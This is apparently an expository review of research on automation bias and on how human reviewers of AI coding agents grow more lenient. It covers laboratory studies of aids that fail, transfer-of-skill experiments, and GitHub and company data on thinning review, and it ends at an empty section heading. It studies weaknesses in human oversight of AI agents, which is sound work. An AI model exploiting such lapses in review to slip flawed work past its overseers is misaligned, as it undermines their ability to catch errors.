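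With four voices, students lost trust only in the living room, where average ratings fell from 45 to 24 out of 100. With one voice, ratings of the living room fell from 47 to 21, but ratings of the other three rooms rose, with the bedroom going from 45 to 68. So trust in one room affected trust in the others, but in the opposite direction from what Muir and Moray found. Perhaps the bad room made the good ones look better. Lopez and colleagues suggest the students may instead have just been learning how reliable the other rooms were. The experiment can't rule this out because it had no group whose lights kept working throughout.

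The number of voices did not detectably affect which rooms students left to the automation, so this is another case in which ratings changed without a matching change in behaviour. If the contrast effect is real, a reviewer who sees her agent's code fail while its emails seem to go well might even come to trust it more with emails.

Earlier research, as Lopez and colleagues describe it, is also divided. In experiments with a simulated pasteurisation plant, operators distrusted only the part that failed. In later studies of aircraft gauges and drones, one faulty component often lowered trust in all the components, even when four drones differed in colour, size and wing shape. In the studies where distrust spread, people often had little time or several things to do at once. The only three studies that lasted several days are among the few in which it did not spread. Perhaps people learn to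 tell the parts of a system apart as they get to know it. If so, the carry-over that Biswas and colleagues measured after ten trials per task might shrink over a year, for trust as well as distrust, though nobody has tested this.

Muir and Moray's results may also be less reliable than their frequent citation suggests. FORRT's atlas entry for *Trust in automation. Part II* lists one replication, by Lee and colleagues in 2021, and records it as failed because the data patterns were inconsistent with the original. The entry rates the study only as a whole, so it doesn't settle whether distrust spreads between functions. The Berlin experiments are the better guide to what a reviewer will check, because they measured checking.

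### One early failure, then twenty correct diagnoses

*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) tested how long the effect of a failure lasts. It used the same spacecraft simulation with 88 engineering students who had passed a test of diagnosing faults by hand. The researchers told all of them that the aid was good but not perfect, and that they should always check its diagnoses. The aid gave half of the students a wrong diagnosis at the start. Within each half, some students saw 5 correct diagnoses and others saw 20 before the aid gave everyone a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session.

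| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20%) |
| One wrong diagnosis at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (5%) |

A single early failure made students much less likely to follow the aid when it failed again later. The result is based on only 11 errors in total, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

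The length of the aid's good record made no significant difference. Students who had never seen the aid fail made fewer errors after 20 correct diagnoses than after 5, the opposite of what Reichenbach and colleagues had expected. This is slightly reassuring about reviewers with long experience of good code. But 20 diagnoses in two hours is a short record compared with a year of approvals, so the experiment can't show what thousands of successes would do.

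Students' trust fell sharply after the early failure and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. The failure also led them to check more, and their checking stayed high after their trust returned. Over the whole session, they opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis, modestly more than the 92.0% opened by students who had not seen the aid fail.

This result is much more encouraging than the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which a single correct task seemed to undo the vigilance that followed a visible failure. The small number of programmers may explain part of the contrast, but the kind of checking may explain more. The Berlin students had learned which readings to open for each diagnosis, so they could check with a few clicks and didn't have to decide each time what to look for, whereas the programmers had to think of their own tests. A routine that takes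 little thought probably survives a run of successes better than a vague intention to be careful.

The kind of failure also differed. The Berlin aid gave bad advice, and any student who accepted it found out about a minute later, when the repair ended and the warning light stayed red. The programmers saw the agent's mistakes because the checks caught them, which gave the programmers some reason to be wary of the agent but also a reason to rely on the checks.

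### Looking without seeing

More checking helps only if people take in what they see. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) reported the experiment with 88 students again, along with a second one that had 56 students in four groups of 14. One group diagnosed every fault by hand. The other three had aids that diagnosed faults and, depending on the group, also recommended repairs or carried them out.

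After 18 correct diagnoses, the aids gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students who had an aid followed it. Of the 14 students working by hand, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. Lack of skill therefore can't explain most of the errors, and the students could very probably have diagnosed the fault without the aid's answer.

Eleven of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened all the readings needed to show that it was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than usual, whereas students who caught the mistake slowed down when the readings didn't fit. This suggested that some students had kept opening the readings without paying attention to what they showed.

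In the experiment with 88 students, the researchers tested this idea by stopping the simulation at the final decision and asking students what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 6 had skipped necessary readings. The other 5 had opened them all, but 4 of those couldn't correctly recall what the readings had shown. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it had been much lower. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, followed it anyway and could give no clear reason. Only 4 of the 77 students who caught the mistake had trouble recalling what they had checked.

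If the shop's software records that the reviewer opened all 200 emails, that is little evidence that she judged where each one should go. Asking her to open more emails might not lead her to judge many more of them. A better check would be to ask her to choose a queue for a few emails before she sees the agent's choice.

Students with an aid also checked slightly less when a check took more effort. They did 97.6% of the necessary checking when two readings were enough, but 91.1% when they also had to intervene in the system and see what happened. The group with the most automated aid skipped these interventions most often. Similarly, trying a refund policy on five awkward cases from last year takes far more effort than looking up the deadline it cites. A busy reviewer might therefore check only the deadline, even though the cases would tell her more about whether the policy is fair.

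These results don't show that the students would have done better without an aid, since complacency can be a real problem and still do less harm than giving up the automation. Students working by hand diagnosed about 91% of faults correctly during the blocks when the others had help, while those with an aid got nearly 100% right as long as the aid was right. If people always do well with a correct diagnosis and follow 43% of wrong ones, the aid does more good than harm until about 21% of its diagnoses are wrong (9/43 ≈ 0.21). This figure is rough because people become more careful after a first failure.

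### Warnings, practice and real failures

Parasuraman and Manzey's review concluded that training can't prevent automation bias. The gains in Berlin seem to contradict this, but much of the conflict disappears when "training" is defined more exactly. Every student in the 2008 experiment received an explicit warning, and 80% of those who had only the warning overlooked the first missed alarm. Those students had also practised on ten faults with an aid that worked perfectly. Their results fit the review's conclusions that instructions and simple practice aren't enough. Students did better when they had encountered an actual failure and found out about it.

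Even experiencing missed alarms in training reduced errors without eliminating them. Two of the 11 students who had experienced them still overlooked the first one in the test. The benefit was also limited to the function that had failed, so Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. Manzey and colleagues also suggest exposing operators to failures in training and cite the 2010 review in support, so Manzey evidently saw no contradiction between that suggestion and the review.

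It is less clear how long the benefits last or whether they extend to experts. In all of these Berlin experiments, students took the test within hours of encountering the failures. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that at work such effects develop over months and years. The review found complacency in experts, but the Berlin participants had only a few days' experience with the simulation. An operator who already has a settled view of the system might learn less from failures.

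### When every failure was a failing test

For a code reviewer, the test suite is like the alarm, and the agent's code is like the life-support system that sometimes breaks. If she has only ever learned of mistakes from failing tests, she is like the students whose alarm always worked in training. She knows that the agent makes mistakes, but she has seen the tests report them every time. Someone may have told her that tests can miss mistakes. The Berlin students had heard a similar warning, and most of them still overlooked the first fault that occurred without an alarm.

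The students in these experiments always had an alarm, even if it sometimes failed. The emails have no test suite, and the experiments don't show how people behave when they know they have no alarm. Knowing this might make the reviewer more careful. A signal that only looks like an alarm may be more dangerous. If her agent marks three of the 200 emails as urgent, she might read those three carefully and skim the other 197, including the one about the kettle.

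A reviewer who has dealt with bugs that passed every test is better prepared, because she has experienced the equivalent of a missed alarm. If she now reads code even when the tests pass, she has practised looking for problems without being alerted to them, and she needs to do the same with the emails. This is probably the habit learned on code that has the best chance of helping with triage.

It may help less with the refund policy. A policy draft is more like the aid's diagnosis, since it gives her a finished answer to accept or test. Students who had learned to watch for missed alarms were no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. To prepare for policy drafts, she would probably need to see the agent produce a convincing draft that turned out to be wrong.

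Her employer could give her such experiences by planting errors. It might slip ten misfiled emails among the 200, or put two contradictory clauses into a draft, and tell her afterwards what she missed. It must tell her, because nothing else in the work would reveal the failure. This is easier with contradictions and wrong deadlines than with unfair terms, since the people who plant an unfair term must first agree that it is unfair.

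The Berlin students also had advantages that a reviewer would not gain from experiencing failures. They chose from a list of at most nine possible faults, they had learned which readings went with each, and a wrong diagnosis always conflicted with something on the screen. Experiencing failures made them more willing to check, and they already knew where to look from their earlier lessons. A reviewer who is just as willing to check but knows no consumer law could read the clause on lost parcels three times and still approve it.

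## Experiments on using skills outside the field where they were learned

The students who supervised the simulated spacecraft trained and took their test on the same machine, but a reviewer who moves from code to refund policies needs her skills to work in a different field. The most encouraging experiments on this come from teaching. Students who learn to program seem to improve at some other kinds of thinking, and a game about bias seems to have improved business students' decisions weeks later. Professionals who used AI to do another department's work had more mixed results.

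### Learning to program

If coding teaches people to think carefully, students who learn to program should get better at other things too. Scherer, Siddiq and Sánchez Viveros (2018), in *The Cognitive Benefits of Learning Computer Programming*, combined 105 studies that compared students who had programming lessons with students who didn't. The studies had 9,139 participants and produced 539 results.

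Scherer and colleagues expressed each result as Hedges' g, which is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation of individual scores. The average effect was 0.49 overall, 0.75 on tests of programming, which they count as near transfer, and 0.47 on tests of anything else, which they count as far transfer. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means that the average student who learned to program scored higher than 68% of those who didn't.

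The effect of 0.75 mostly reflects students learning to program in programming lessons. The effect of 0.47 for far transfer is more surprising because, as Scherer and colleagues recount, Sala and Gobet had reviewed research on chess, music and memory training and concluded that such transfer may not exist.

But the far effect depends heavily on what the comparison students were doing. It was 0.64 when they had no special training, and only 0.15 when they were an active control group, which had other training aimed at the tested skill. An effect of 0.15 puts the average programming student ahead of 56% of the comparison group.

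The 0.15 can understate the wider benefit of programming. In one of the studies, some children learned the visual programming language Scratch and others trained directly in reasoning before both groups took a reasoning test. If programming lessons do as well as direct training in the skill being tested, they have a real benefit. The 0.64, however, may partly reflect the excitement of doing something new, which another new activity could also have produced.

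For the online shop, the lower figure is probably the better guide, because the alternative to its code reviewer is someone who has also spent the year working. The shop could give the refund policy to a colleague from the complaints desk, who has dealt with refunds all year and learned things about customers that no reasoning test measures.

The benefits also differed by skill. The last column of this table is a rough guess at where each skill would matter in reviewing a policy.

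| Skill tested | Average effect (g) | 95% interval | Possible use on a refund policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative thinking | 0.73 | 0.27 to 1.20 | Inventing awkward cases |
| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.34 to 0.80 | Redoing the sums |
| Metacognition | 0.44 | 0.01 to 0.88 | Noticing that one hasn't understood a clause |
| Reasoning | 0.37 | 0.23 to 0.52 | Finding rules that conflict |
| Spatial skills | 0.37 | 0.08 to 0.67 | None |
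| Other school subjects | 0.28 | 0.14 to 0.42 | Knowing the subject |
| Literacy | −0.02 | −0.12 to 0.08 | Judging how customers will read it |

Metacognition (planning, monitoring and evaluating one's own thinking) is the closest of these to an oversight habit. Its average effect is respectable, but the interval around it extends almost to zero. Literacy didn't improve, though few studies tested it, and the lessons in those studies may not have been meant to improve it.

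Some of the tests counted as far transfer were close to what the courses taught. Several courses used Logo, a language in which pupils program geometric shapes, and then tested the pupils on geometry. Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements would predict a gain there. Ten extreme results from five studies also raised the averages, and without them the far-transfer average falls from 0.47 to 0.39.

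Longer courses did not produce larger effects, which gives no support to the idea that benefits build up with practice. However, the average course lasted 25 hours and the longest 120, so the effect of a working year is unknown. Most participants were schoolchildren, and they were learning to write programs rather than to check programs written by an AI. The meta-analysis therefore makes it more plausible that coding helps people think about other subjects, but it contains no evidence about experienced reviewers.

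### Teaching a rule and then giving no reminder

In the 1980s, Richard Nisbett and other psychologists taught people statistical rules directly, such as the rule that large samples are more reliable than small ones, to see whether people would apply them to everyday problems. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes the results of this and similar early training as mixed. The training reliably improved reasoning in specific subjects, but often failed to help with new kinds of problem unless it was extensive, such as a whole statistics course, or people knew they were being tested.

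A reviewer at work has no such cue. She may know that three passing runs don't prove that a randomly failing test is fixed, yet glance at four of 200 emails, see that they are sorted well, and conclude that the rest are fine. Sceptics of this kind of training have argued that it teaches people to correct a bias only when something reminds them to.

Sellier and colleagues tested this kind of transfer with graduate students at HEC Paris, a business school. The students played a detective game for 80 to 100 minutes. The game tempted them into confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. It then explained the bias, showed each player where they had fallen for it, and set practice problems. One lesson taught players to test a rule of the form "if P, then Q" by looking for a P without a Q instead of collecting more Ps with Qs. Programmers do much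 the same when they look for an input that breaks their code.

In an ordinary class, a different teacher gave the students a business case in which they had to decide whether a motor-racing team should race despite a risk of engine failure. A graph of the temperatures at which engines had failed before looked inconclusive on its own. Students had to compare it with a second graph, of races without failures, to see that the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, and the students had no way of knowing that it was connected to the game.

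Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8% made the worse choice and raced, compared with 72.2% of the 108 who hadn't. The difference is about 13 percentage points, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 24. *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field*, as first printed, reported that trained students were 29% less likely to race, but the journal's current abstract gives 19%, which matches the percentages.

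The benefit didn't fade detectably. Among students who had played 11 days before the case, 56.8% chose to race, compared with 63.2% of those who had played six or seven weeks before. The students' written reasons suggest that the trained group was less one-sided in searching for evidence. Trained students were also less confident in their decisions, whichever option they chose.

The main weakness is that students chose when to play, so the two groups might have differed from the start. The trained students scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, but those scores didn't predict who chose to race. The gap in racing rates was also larger among the 94 students who played within three days of the case, before or after (48.0% against 72.7%). The game most likely caused the difference, although a randomised experiment would be much more convincing.

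This result supports the view that coding can teach a discipline that works elsewhere. People applied a rule about looking for contrary evidence to a new subject, in a new format and without a prompt. But almost three in five of the trained students still made the worse choice, even though the graph they needed was in front of them. The reviewer of a refund policy would have to find the equivalent evidence, perhaps in a folder of old disputes.

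The game also named and explained the bias, and it showed players the same rule in several forms, including card problems, a cake recipe and a guess about whether someone is an extravert. A year of code review usually does neither. The shop could do both for its reviewer by spelling out the rule and having her practise it on a few emails and policy clauses.

### Training people to know when they are wrong

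A reviewer who can't judge a clause may still do well if she realises this and asks someone else. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2019 that people can learn this kind of self-knowledge on one task and use it on another. Volunteers made simple visual judgements over several sessions and rated their confidence in each one. One group received feedback on its confidence ratings, and the other only on its judgements. The first group's confidence came to match its accuracy better, both on the visual task and on a memory task it hadn't practised.

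Rouy and colleagues published a less hopeful replication in 2022, which corrected two problems with the original experiment. Volunteers in the original earned rewards only after the first session, so they may simply have started trying harder. The instructions for the confidence scale also didn't match how the rewards worked. The replication found moderate evidence that the training had no effect even on the practised task, which would mean there was no improvement in confidence to transfer.

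That leaves little reason to expect feedback on code to teach a reviewer when to doubt her judgement of policy. The trained students in Sellier and colleagues' study were less confident, but being less sure in general wouldn't help her choose which clause to show a lawyer.

### Technologists who wrote marketing articles

An experiment at IG Group, a British financial technology company, more closely resembles the move from code to policy. In *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI lets people in one occupation do another occupation's work as well as people in that occupation. Employees planned an article for the company's website and then wrote it. The researchers randomly chose which employees could use the company's own generative AI tool.

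The first group was web analysts, who write such articles as part of their job. The second was marketing specialists, who work in a related area but don't usually write them. The third was software developers and data scientists, whose jobs have nothing to do with marketing. The group sizes come from Rand (2026), *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts*, and most of the scores, on a scale from 1 to 5, come from Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026).

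| Group | People | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web analysts | 12 | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 26 | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Developers and data scientists | 40 | 3.02 | 4.05 | About 3.4 |

AI closed the gap in planning, and technologists who used it planned better than web analysts who worked without it. In writing, the marketing specialists scored nearly as high as the web analysts, but the technologists scored about half a point lower.

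The technologists' articles were no better with AI than without it. Harvard Business Review reports an average score of 3.38 with AI and 3.42 without, while Rand reports 3.42 with AI. The two accounts differ too little to matter. AI probably saved the technologists a lot of time, because it cut the average writing time across all participants from 87 minutes to 22.

These groups are small. If the researchers split each one evenly, only six web analysts wrote with AI and six without, so one unusually good or bad writer could have noticeably changed an average. The half-point gap is more believable because the marketing specialists, a larger group, scored almost the same as the web analysts.

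Edward McFowland, one of the researchers, told Rand that planning follows a template and that technical people are used to such structured thinking. Writing is less structured. Drafting a refund policy involves both structured and less structured work. A programmer could probably check as well as anyone in the company that a draft covers late, damaged and lost parcels, but she might be much worse at judging whether the wording will make a customer feel cheated if their parcel went to a neighbour.

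### Edits by the wrong standard

In *Hitting the ‘GenAI wall’* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026), interviews with the participants suggested why the technologists did worse. They treated the articles like technical documentation, which should be short, clear and direct. They cut phrases they saw as marketing spin, made articles shorter than is best for search engine ranking, and removed calls to action, the lines that invite a reader to do something, such as open an account. The marketing specialists knew what these parts were for and improved them.

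Not every technologist edited this way. One data scientist admitted not fully understanding the AI's suggestions and said, "I added random stuff to make it more 'marketing.'" Many others deferred to the AI too much and, according to Harvard Business Review, just pasted its text into their articles. A company that looked only at how often its reviewers change a draft could conclude that its best reviewers are the ones who, like the data scientist, overrule the AI for bad reasons.

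The cuts are the closest these experiments come to showing an oversight habit doing harm outside its field. These people applied a good standard for documentation to text with a different purpose, which led them to delete a call to action that someone with no standard would have had no reason to remove.

Code reviewers have similar standards that could lead them to make policies worse. For example, programmers dislike stating the same rule in two places because someone may later change one and forget the other. But a customer may read only the section of a refund policy on lost parcels, so the deadline may need to appear there as well as in the general terms. A code reviewer who deletes the second mention will think she has improved the draft, and no test will detect the mistake.

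However, the edits may not have lowered the scores. Neither Harvard Business Review nor Rand gives a score for the AI's unedited draft. If that draft would have scored 3.9, the technologists made it worse. If it would have scored 3.4, their changes made little difference on balance, and the marketing specialists scored higher because they improved it. The claim that the edits did harm rests on the researchers' interviews and their reading of the changes.

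The scores also depend on judgement. IG's head of research supplied the scoring chart, which Rand describes as covering clarity and writing competence. Nobody reports whether customers read the technologists' articles less or opened fewer accounts. The same difficulty would arise with refund policies, where a company can more easily measure whether its reviewers meet its standard than whether the standard is right.

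### Ignorance of marketing or habits from code?

The technologists differed from the marketing specialists in at least two ways. They knew less about marketing, and they had spent their careers on code and data. The experiment can't separate the effects of these two differences. Vendraminelli and colleagues explain the result by "knowledge distance", meaning how far a person's expertise is from the task, which doesn't require any habit to have carried over. Other people who know little about marketing, such as nurses or accountants, might have found the calls to action just as pointless.

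To isolate the effect of working with code, a researcher would need a comparison group that knows equally little about marketing but has never worked with code, such as IG's accountants. If the accountants made the same cuts, ignorance of marketing would be enough to explain them. If they left the draft alone and scored higher, the technologists' habits would be the likelier cause. It would also help to include developers who had once worked in marketing, because their articles would show whether knowing the field is enough to prevent the cuts in people who have the same habits.

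Even a result that pointed to habits might not apply to reviewers of coding agents. The participants were writing their own articles with an AI's help, and their experience in building software and analysing data may not have included supervising an agent.

The results also depend on the tool, since the experiment took place in 2024 and newer models write better. Candelon and Bojinov expect the limits they found to shift as AI improves. A better draft would help people who paste it in unchanged, but it might be less helpful to people who edit by the wrong standard, because their edits can do more damage to a good draft.

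Still, the advice is much the same whether the cause was ignorance or habit. Candelon and Bojinov recommend teaching people the basics of the new field rather than more about AI, because the technologists were already good with AI tools. For the shop's reviewer, that would mean a week with the complaints team before she takes over the refund policy. As in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, knowing the subject seems to matter more than experience with AI.

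### Consultants who followed the AI to a wrong answer

Knowing the field does not always protect people, though. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) gave 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group tasks much like their daily work. Some had no AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 along with videos and documents on how to use it well. The journal published the results in March 2026, but the consultants used the version of GPT-4 available at the end of April 2023, which is now very old.

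About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a new shoe. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this well. The other half used a spreadsheet and interview notes to advise a company on which of its brands had the most growth potential. The researchers had revised this case until GPT-4 got it wrong. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the interviews contained details that changed the answer.

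| Result | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the shoe work (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60% |
| Average time on the brand case | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the brand advice (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants could solve the brand case, since five in six did so without AI. With AI, the share fell by about 19 percentage points. Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) attributes the drop to consultants relying too much on GPT-4's analysis, which handled the numbers correctly but missed the point of the interviews. Some students with the spacecraft aid had made the same kind of mistake.

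The researchers designed the case to make GPT-4 fail, so the 19-point difference doesn't measure how often AI misleads consultants. A current model might well detect the clue in the interviews. But consultants can still be misled on tasks that current models get wrong, and they can't easily tell which tasks those are.

Guidance on using AI slightly improved the shoe work, but consultants who received it did worse on the brand case than those who had only GPT-4. The second difference could be chance (p is about 0.08). If it is real, training that helped people use AI on a task where it was reliable hurt their work on one where it wasn't. That would resemble a reviewer whose efficient routine for testable code works poorly on policy. But each consultant did only one of the two kinds of task, so the experiment didn't test whether habits learned on one carry over to the other.

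Experience in the job seemed to help. Newer consultants were about 12 percentage points less likely to find the right brand than longer-serving ones, whether or not they had AI. The experiment can't show whether experience with code would also have helped, because only 1.6% of the consultants had a first degree in computer science.

The coherence scores are a warning for anyone who reviews work without an answer key. The graders, who were other consultants and business students, didn't know which brand was right. They were asked to rate how clear, persuasive and well supported the advice was, so giving wrong answers high marks wasn't a mistake. Using AI raised the marks for both right and wrong answers. After adjusting for differences between the consultants, wrong advice written with AI scored about 7, while right advice written without it scored about 6. This comparison is rough because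 only 20 consultants without AI chose the wrong brand.

If the shop's managers judge refund policies mainly by how well written they are, they may prefer a flawed policy from the agent to a sound one from the complaints desk.

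## Records of how reviewers of coding agents change with experience

Whether experience with code helps a reviewer elsewhere depends on which habits it forms. Records from public code projects, one company and an AI developer show part of what reviewers did over months of real work. People who supervise coding agents approve more as they gain experience. The records don't show whether these people are becoming careless or have good reason to relax.

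### Four hundred reviewers over seven months

On GitHub, a code-sharing site, an agent submits its work as a pull request, a proposed change that people can discuss before it is added to the project. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed agents' pull requests at least ten times in the first seven months of 2025. Most of the pull requests came from Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. Each of the 11,429 reviews ended in an approval, a request for changes or just a comment. The study compared the earliest tenth of each person's reviews with the latest tenth.

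| | First tenth of reviews | Last tenth of reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Requested changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Only commented | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Comments on specific lines, per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |
| Words in those comments, per review | 18.6 | 13.5 |

Approval rose by 14.5 percentage points, and comments on specific lines fell by 22%. The typical reviewer probably changed less. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up with the same data, reports nearly the same approval rates and bases them on the 173 people who had done at least 20 reviews. When Yu and colleagues split the records of all 400 reviewers into an early and a late half, approval rose by 6.7 points, from 30.1% to 36.8%.

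About 52% of the reviewers became more approving, 28% became less approving and the rest stayed the same. Little can be concluded about individuals from these shares, because half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer. In a record that short, a reviewer with a constant approval rate of one third would often show a 20-point gap between the two halves by chance. However, the average shift across 400 people is much too consistent to be due to chance.

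The approval rate counts reviews, not changes, and one change can go through several reviews. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) found that Copilot's changes received an average of 3.6 human reviews each. If only the last of those reviews approves the change, 28% of reviews are approvals. If later changes needed only 2.4 reviews, the figure would be 42%. The whole rise could therefore come from changes needing fewer rounds, either because the agents improved, because reviewers learned to give them clearer instructions, or because reviewers stopped asking for a third round.

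### Calendar time, size and human authors

Yu and colleagues checked three other explanations. One is that approval rose during 2025 regardless of reviewers' experience, perhaps because the agents got better. For each reviewer, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the number of earlier reviews and the date. More earlier reviews predicted more approvals for 65% of reviewers, while a later date did so for only 46%. This control is limited because a person's review count rises with the date, and a record of 17 reviews provides little data for separating their effects.

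The median size of agents' changes stayed almost flat, so smaller changes did not make the work easier to approve. The work could still have become easier in other ways, since a change of 60 lines can be trivial or very hard to get right.

Finally, reviewers do not appear to have become more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues collected 11,415 reviews of changes that people had written for the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' changes in 30.7% of reviews and people's changes in 37.8%. By June, approval for people had fallen to 29.1%, and approval for agents was about 10 points higher. The human figures are unreliable after June, with only 207 reviews in July, and Yu, Liu and Zhang later described the human trend as having no clear direction.

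Reviewers had evidently not become more lenient in general, but the comparison can't rule out changes in the agents' code. Developers may also have started giving agents the easy fixes and keeping the hard ones, which would raise approval for agents and lower it for people even if reviewers hadn't changed.

### Lenient towards agents but not towards people

In these results, the leniency seems to transfer from one agent to another but not to human authors.

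The evidence on different agents comes from 108 people who had reviewed work by at least two of them. Among people who had reviewed an agent's work at least five times, average approval rose by 9.8 points for Copilot, 9.4 for Codex and 8.7 for Devin. It fell by 10.3 points for Cursor, but that figure comes from ten people. Yu and colleagues take the similar rises as a sign that the reviewers changed, since it would be a coincidence if three companies' agents had improved by about the same amount. They also warn that 75 combinations of reviewer and agent are too few for a proper test.

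Even a larger sample of this kind wouldn't prove that leniency carried over. Someone who reviews Copilot and Devin over the same months could come to trust each one on its own record. A better test would look at people who had reviewed one agent for months and then started reviewing another. If they approved the second agent's first few changes more readily than a beginner would, something must have carried over from their earlier reviewing.

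The contrast with human authors is based on more data, although it compares monthly averages and doesn't track the same individuals over time. If the contrast is right, reviewers learned to treat coding agents differently from human authors, rather than just learning to skim code. This fits the finding of Longoni and colleagues that people see AI systems as more alike than they see other people.

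This pattern is worrying for the reviewer at the online shop. If her leniency is tied to the agent rather than to code review, she will also be lenient with the customer emails, because the same agent sorted them. However, none of the reviewers in these records was working on emails, and Biswas and colleagues found only partial carry-over between tasks.

### Habituation or justified trust

Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, meaning that after many good experiences reviewers inspect less without deciding to. Their main evidence is that comments fell by about half a comment per review among people whose approval rate rose by more than 10 points, but didn't fall among those whose rate stayed about the same. They argue that a reviewer who had rationally come to trust the agent would approve more but inspect just as closely.

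That argument uses comments as a measure of inspection, but people mostly comment when they find something. A reviewer who reads every line of a faultless change may leave no comment. If the code improved, the same reviewers would therefore approve more and comment less, even if they read just as closely as before. Inspecting less can also be rational, because when flaws become rarer, close reading finds fewer of them for the time it takes.

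Yu, Liu and Zhang analysed 10,104 of the comments that reviewers still wrote and found no decline there either. Later comments were as long as earlier ones, used as varied a vocabulary, and referred to specific code and suggested actions about as often. But the median comment was only 11 words long, so there was little room for them to get worse.

The median time between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it also rose, from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours. Most of that time is presumably waiting, so the increase suggests a growing backlog but doesn't show how long anyone spent reading.

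The quality of the code that reviewers approved would show whether they had good reason to relax. The share of approved changes that were flawed should have stayed level or fallen if reviewers relaxed because the agents improved, and risen if they relaxed for no good reason. Yu and colleagues had no measure of quality, which they call a crucial limitation.

Kraishan provides some of the missing data, using the same collection of agents' changes and nearly the same months. Within 90 days of acceptance, developers had reverted (undone) 14.5% of Devin's changes, 12.5% of Copilot's and 6.1% of Codex's, compared with 11.5% of changes written by people. By this measure, it wasn't reckless for reviewers to approve agents' work about as readily as people's.

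The ranking of the agents fits justified trust less well. Across all repeat reviewers, approval rose most for Copilot, by 9.1 points, although its changes lasted no better than people's. It rose by only 1.8 points for Codex, whose changes developers undid about half as often. But the Codex estimate could be anywhere from −6.4 to +9.6 points, so the ranking might be due to chance. Kraishan's rates are also averages for the whole period, so an agent that began badly and improved could have justified a large rise in approval and still have a mediocre average.

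More data on code quality may not quickly settle whether reviewers' trust in agents is justified. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026) compares studies that track agents' code after projects accept it, and argues that the conclusion depends on the measure used. In one of those studies, files from agents disappeared at about the same rate as files from people, but developers made corrective fixes to the agents' files about one and a half times as often. The deletion rate would support reviewers' trust, but the fix rate might not. Approval is a poor substitute for either measure. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) examined 1,210 accepted bug fixes by agents and found that acceptance didn't reliably reflect the quality of the code.

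Approval rates also leave out pull requests that nobody reviewed. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding by Duma and colleagues that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no record of human review, though people may have read some of these without recording it. A reviewer who stopped reviewing altogether would drop out of the data of Yu and colleagues instead of raising the approval rate, so the rate could miss the worst cases of complacency.

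### A company where review thinned and reverts stayed flat

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one business software company's records of reviewing and rough signs of quality. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI. By the end of the study period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-written. It had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

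Reviewers coped by reviewing a smaller share of changes, down from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The median reviewer still wrote comments in about three reviews a month, but the number of changes they approved without comment roughly doubled.

Reverts did not become more common relative to the number of changes, and developers were not especially likely to submit a bug fix in the week or two after the company accepted one of their AI-written changes. This is some evidence that the comments that disappeared hadn't been preventing many serious faults. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that slowly becomes harder to maintain, which a careful human reader might have caught.

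The number of reviews with comments held steady at three a month, which suggests that workload drove the change more than familiarity did. People seem to have spread a fixed amount of attention over more code. AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, which is hard to reconcile with a habit of approving AI code with little scrutiny.

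The reason a reviewer approves code without comment affects whether the habit transfers. If the shop's reviewer does it because forty changes are waiting, she may well read a single refund policy with care. She will probably give the policy little scrutiny too if she does it because she believes the agent rarely errs. Yu and colleagues can't separate the two reasons, since their reviewers gained experience and a backlog at the same time. The 200 emails would be a problem in either case, since competing tasks also made laboratory operators miss failures.

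### Letting the agent run, and stopping it more often

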